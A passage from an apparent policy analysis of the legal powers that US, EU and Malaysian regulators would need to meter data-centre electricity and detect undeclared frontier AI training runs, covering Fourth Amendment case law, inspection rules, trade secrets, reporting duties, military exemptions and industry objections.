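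BIS might be able to make metering a condition of a licence. Since January 2026 it has considered sales of H200 chips to China case by case, and the Chinese buyer must screen its customers, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Requiring a power meter would be a similar but much bigger demand. But BIS can attach conditions only where it requires a licence, and in July it approved licence-free deliveries of AI chips to the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there.

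BIS's authority over computing services is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity. BIS then supported a bill to give it that power, but Congress never passed the bill. Another measure attached to the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, has remote-access provisions that might settle the question.

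States regulate electricity service, so a state could probably require large data centres to accept a fast meter as a condition of connection, though a federal law might override that requirement. The office of one of the FRONTIER Act's authors says the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

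### Is a power reading a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat camera at a house, saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually hot, and concluded that somebody was growing marijuana under lamps. The Supreme Court held that using the camera was a search, even though it couldn't see through the walls.

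Inferring a data centre's computing from its heat is much like the thermal imaging in *Kyllo*, but that ruling protects the details of a home. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Court allowed environmental officials to photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, so satellite images of cooling towers are probably lawful.

Power meters raise the harder question of whether recording electricity use counts as a search. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit considered an Illinois city whose utility recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. The court held that this was a search because the pattern of use could show when people were at home and which appliances they ran. It still found the search reasonable because the utility's staff, not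 the police, collected the data, there was little risk of prosecution, and the city had good reasons to modernise its grid.

The court warned that its conclusion could change if a city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A compute meter would raise both concerns. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated takes 20 readings a second, or 18,000 for every one the Naperville meters took, and its purpose is to find possible breaches of a rule. A law would be easier to defend if it made breaches civil matters and kept the readings from the police.

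The analogy is also weak in a way that helps the regulator, because a company with 10,000 chips has a much smaller claim to privacy than a family at home. A court might find that the readings reveal nothing the Constitution protects. Kerr (2018) notes in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the ruling may apply only until smart meters come into general public use.

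A regulator might have a stronger legal position if it got the readings from the electricity supplier. Under the "third-party doctrine", people lose some protection for information that they voluntarily share with a business. The Seventh Circuit doubted that this applied to home electricity data, because nobody meaningfully chooses to share data by having electricity. A data-centre company that negotiates its own grid connection, and could generate its own power, has more choice.

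*Kyllo* and *Naperville* would matter much more if thresholds fell. One treaty proposal would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which could run in a home garage.

### Inspecting a business

After an alarm, a regulator needs to see records and perhaps visit the site. The US Supreme Court's decision in *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015) limits how a law can demand this access. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer on request, and an owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court struck down the requirement to show the register because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing punishment.

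The ruling leaves a lot of room for a compute law. The Court did not object to the duty to keep records, so a law could probably require a job register. It also said that officers could issue an administrative subpoena without probable cause to believe that anyone had broken a rule. A regulator could therefore demand the entry for a particular server after an alarm, provided the operator had a chance to object first, though most operators probably wouldn't object.

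An inspection at two hours' notice is harder to defend because the operator would have little time to object, but any delay could let a cheating operator destroy evidence. In *Patel*, the Court dealt with a similar worry by saying that officers who reasonably suspected tampering could guard a register until a hearing. A compute law could require the operator to preserve its records immediately and provide for a judge on call, or it could let the regulator obtain a warrant in advance.

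Inspectors need no warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard, set three conditions for these warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary to it, and the law must limit their time, place and scope well enough to replace a warrant. Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* lists the only four such industries the Court has recognised: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards.

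AI developers might seem to be a fifth closely regulated industry. The Court refused to add hotels partly because they posed no comparable risk to the public, and frontier AI is arguably more dangerous than hotels. But the Court also objected that most of the rules for hotels apply to many other businesses, and the same is true of the rules for data centres. AI also has very little history of close regulation. A legislature would be unwise to rely on this exception, especially since Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads *Patel* as narrowing it.

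*Burger* also concerned occasional visits. A meter that runs continuously is hard to limit by time, so the law would have to limit what the meter records and who can see the results.

### Trade secrets and the meter itself

Operators could also claim compensation for lost secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency using its test data to assess competitors' products and disclosing some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe Monsanto compensation for data submitted while the law promised secrecy, but not for data submitted later, when the law already said how the agency might use it.

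A compute law should state from the start who may see the readings and for what purpose. The comparison with Monsanto is imperfect, because Monsanto was applying for permission to sell a pesticide, and the Court treated disclosure as a condition of that permission. An AI company that runs computers on its own land may not have asked the government for anything. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable government benefit. If a regulator published an AI company's readings, the company could make a similar argument about permission to run its computers, even if the law had warned it that the readings might be published. If the regulator kept the readings confidential, the company would have little loss to seek compensation for.

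Forcing operators to accept a regulator's meter might count as taking their property. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a law forcing a landlord to accept a permanent cable-television box took her property, even though the box was small. The Court distinguished this from rules that make owners install their own equipment, such as smoke detectors. A law could avoid the problem by having operators buy and own the meters, which the regulator would seal and inspect.

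### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act already requires developers to record some compute data. The technical documentation for a general-purpose model must include the amount of computation used to train it, the training time, and its known or estimated energy use. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will.

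That notification isn't an incident trigger, though, because it applies to every model of that size and the developer does the counting.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can ask a developer for any information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and may ask for access to the source code. The Commission could probably obtain the power logs of a particular training run this way, since the logs would help it check the figures in the documentation.

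But the powers apply to the developer and its model. They do not clearly let officials enter a data centre, install a meter, or order a separate cloud company to send continuous readings. A European compute trigger would therefore need new legislation.

Another obstacle is that the act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, or models built solely for scientific research. A company caught in an undeclared training run would say that the run was exempt on these grounds. The Commission's suggested compromise covers only models that escape from a test, so it wouldn't apply to a training run whose model never left the company.

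The two-week notice can fall due as soon as a developer knows that a model will reach the threshold, which may be well before training ends. That would make little sense if, as the company argues, the act ignored models until they went on sale. This counterargument is probably good enough to support a request for information about a large run, but no court seems to have tested it.

Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* imposes a binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all of the evaluation bodies the study identified had no power to act on their findings, so an alarm sent to one of them might not lead to any action.

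### Energy reports arrive too late

Energy law already requires some of the same data for other reasons. According to TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy performance every year.

In the United States, H.R. 9183, a bill introduced in June 2026, would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to submit yearly environmental reports to the EPA. According to Broadband Breakfast, the reports would be public except for confidential commercial information. If an operator filed nothing, the agency would first ask it to correct this and could impose a penalty only after six months. The bill does not specify the size of the penalty.

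An annual total of electricity use would be nearly useless for noticing an incident. A site that draws 40 megawatts on average uses about 350,000 megawatt-hours a year. Training a model with 10^25 operations on 10,000 H100s takes 29 days and uses about 7,600 megawatt-hours, or 2% of the total. A hot summer could change the site's consumption by that much. If the chips would otherwise have been busy with inference, the training run might not change the total at all.

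The reporting delay is just as bad. If the report for 2027 were due in March 2028, a secret run in January 2027 would be more than a year old by then. If the operator didn't file, the agency couldn't penalise it until September 2028.

Annual reports could still help set up a compute trigger by giving a regulator a list of large sites and a rough figure to compare with each site's declaration.

Whether a regulator could use environmental data to oversee AI depends on the law under which the data was collected. In *Naperville*, the court relied partly on the utility's promise not to give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order, so quietly passing environmental data to an AI inspectorate would risk a lawsuit. A new law should specify which agencies may share the data and what each may do with it. Operators will probably accept the sharing of annual totals more readily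 than the sharing of readings that show when they train models.

Malaysia plans a rule that is closer to a trigger. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. The aim is to catch companies that import chips legally and then smuggle them to China. If a site declares thousands of chips but uses hardly any power, the chips may be elsewhere.

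Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that power use can't give an accurate count of chips, partly because companies may leave new chips in storage for months. A mismatch between power use and declared chips could still justify a question. Malaysia's plan applies only to chips under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and the government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027.

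### Who would have to report?

The duty could fall on the developer, on the company that runs the hardware, or on the electricity supplier.

| Who reports | What it could report | What it may not know or disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The purpose of each job and who approved it | May conceal its own breach |
| Cloud company | Customers, chip-hours and telemetry | The purpose of a customer's job |
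| Owner of a building that others fill with their own chips | Power and cooling for each tenant | Who ultimately uses the chips |
| Electricity supplier | Power drawn from the grid | Anything inside the site, including its own generators |

Most of these duties should probably fall on the company that runs the hardware, because it can identify the job that produced a reading. If it rents the chips out, it would have to ask the customer, who should have their own duty to answer. An electricity supplier could report a large new load but would be poorly placed to investigate it.

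Cloud companies would need to know who their customers are. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight treaty proposals, of which five would require reports on compute use but only two would require compute providers to check customers' identities. The new export rule already requires suppliers to ask foreign data centres about these checks. A domestic law could impose a similar duty for large rentals and also require that the customer's stated purpose be kept with the record of chip activity.

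Confidentiality agreements are a practical obstacle. An analyst told The Straits Times that most Malaysian operators have promised to keep their clients' details secret. A statute can override such a promise, but it has to do so clearly. A US statute would also have to be consistent with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what cloud companies may voluntarily tell the government about their customers. The regulator could first ask for an account number and the number of chips, and ask for the customer's name only if the explanation was inadequate.

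Chip makers can impose duties by contract. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will now require foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia will use the software to verify chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. Because the software already collects power and activity readings, much of the infrastructure for compute reports will soon exist abroad without any statute. But Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can't disable a chip. Nvidia has also announced no penalties for refusing to run it, and could drop the requirement at any time.

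False alarms could be expensive. If an inspector stopped a job on 10,000 chips for a day and the chips rented for $2 an hour, the customer would lose $480,000 of computing. An alarm alone should therefore never stop a job. A cloud company that reports a customer in good faith also needs protection from lawsuits if the alarm is false. American banks have this protection when they report suspicious transactions.

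The law should also set lower penalties for operators that report their own violations. In June 2026, BIS fined Bosch, a German manufacturer, $36 million for unlicensed shipments that Bosch had disclosed itself, half the shipments' value of $72 million. Four months earlier, BIS had fined Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, twice the value of its illegal shipments, the legal maximum. The cases differed in other ways, but BIS presented the Bosch settlement as an example of the benefits of self-disclosure. A compute law could go further and waive penalties for an operator that corrects its declaration before an alarm goes off.

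### Sites abroad and military sites

A country can most easily regulate data centres on its own territory, where it controls the land and the electricity supply. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that sells its model in Europe, so the Commission can question an American company about a training run in Texas, but it would need American cooperation to install a meter there.

The United States can impose requirements on foreign sites through conditions on the chips it exports. Enforcing them depends on help from the host country, which may know very little about who has the chips. Malaysia's trade minister told parliament on 1 December that officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips, and he had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Export conditions also don't apply to a site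 that uses only Chinese chips.

Military sites would probably be exempt. The AI Act excludes models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU's energy reports leave out data centres that exclusively serve defence or civil protection. An American law would very likely exempt military sites too.

A blanket exemption for military work would let a developer with a defence contract hide an undeclared run by labelling it as military. The law could instead exempt military work from the ordinary regulator but require the operator to declare it to a security-cleared inspector elsewhere in the government. The inspector would tell the regulator only whether the declared work explained an alarm.

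### Objections from industry and civil-liberties groups

The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the Chip Security Act's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes this and draws a comparison with 1998, when Congress, with his vote, put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of American rules. He fears that customers will likewise turn to Chinese chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

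This is a serious objection to building monitoring into exported chips. It applies much less to a meter on an American building, which foreign buyers of chips would never encounter. Nvidia's own decision to require tracking software abroad also weakens the claim that location checks are infeasible. That claim is more plausible for current probes and activity detectors, which researchers have tried on only a few chips. A legislature could require probes only after a trial in a working data centre.

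Companies might also move their training to countries without meters. A law could discourage this by covering every site a company uses to train models for the domestic market, wherever it is, though regulators would have to rely on companies' declarations for many of these sites.

Civil-liberties groups have a different worry. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, welcomed the finding in *Naperville* that detailed electricity data deserves constitutional protection, and had also supported the hotel owners in *Patel*. A critic with these views could reasonably expect a compute law to expand. Police might later use a meter installed to find secret training, and lawmakers might extend a duty to identify large cloud customers to cover small ones.

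The best protection for privacy is a high threshold written into the statute, so that only the legislature can lower it. A rule that starts at thousands of chips affects large organisations and almost no individuals. But as chips and algorithms improve, there is pressure to lower thresholds, and a legislature that cared about privacy might have to accept missing some smaller clusters.

Limits on storage would help too, but they could make investigations harder. Incidents can take more than a year to surface, as the visa applications did, so deleting all readings after a month would destroy evidence. The operator could instead keep the detailed readings under the regulator's seal for two years, and the regulator would need a court order to open any that had not set off an alarm.
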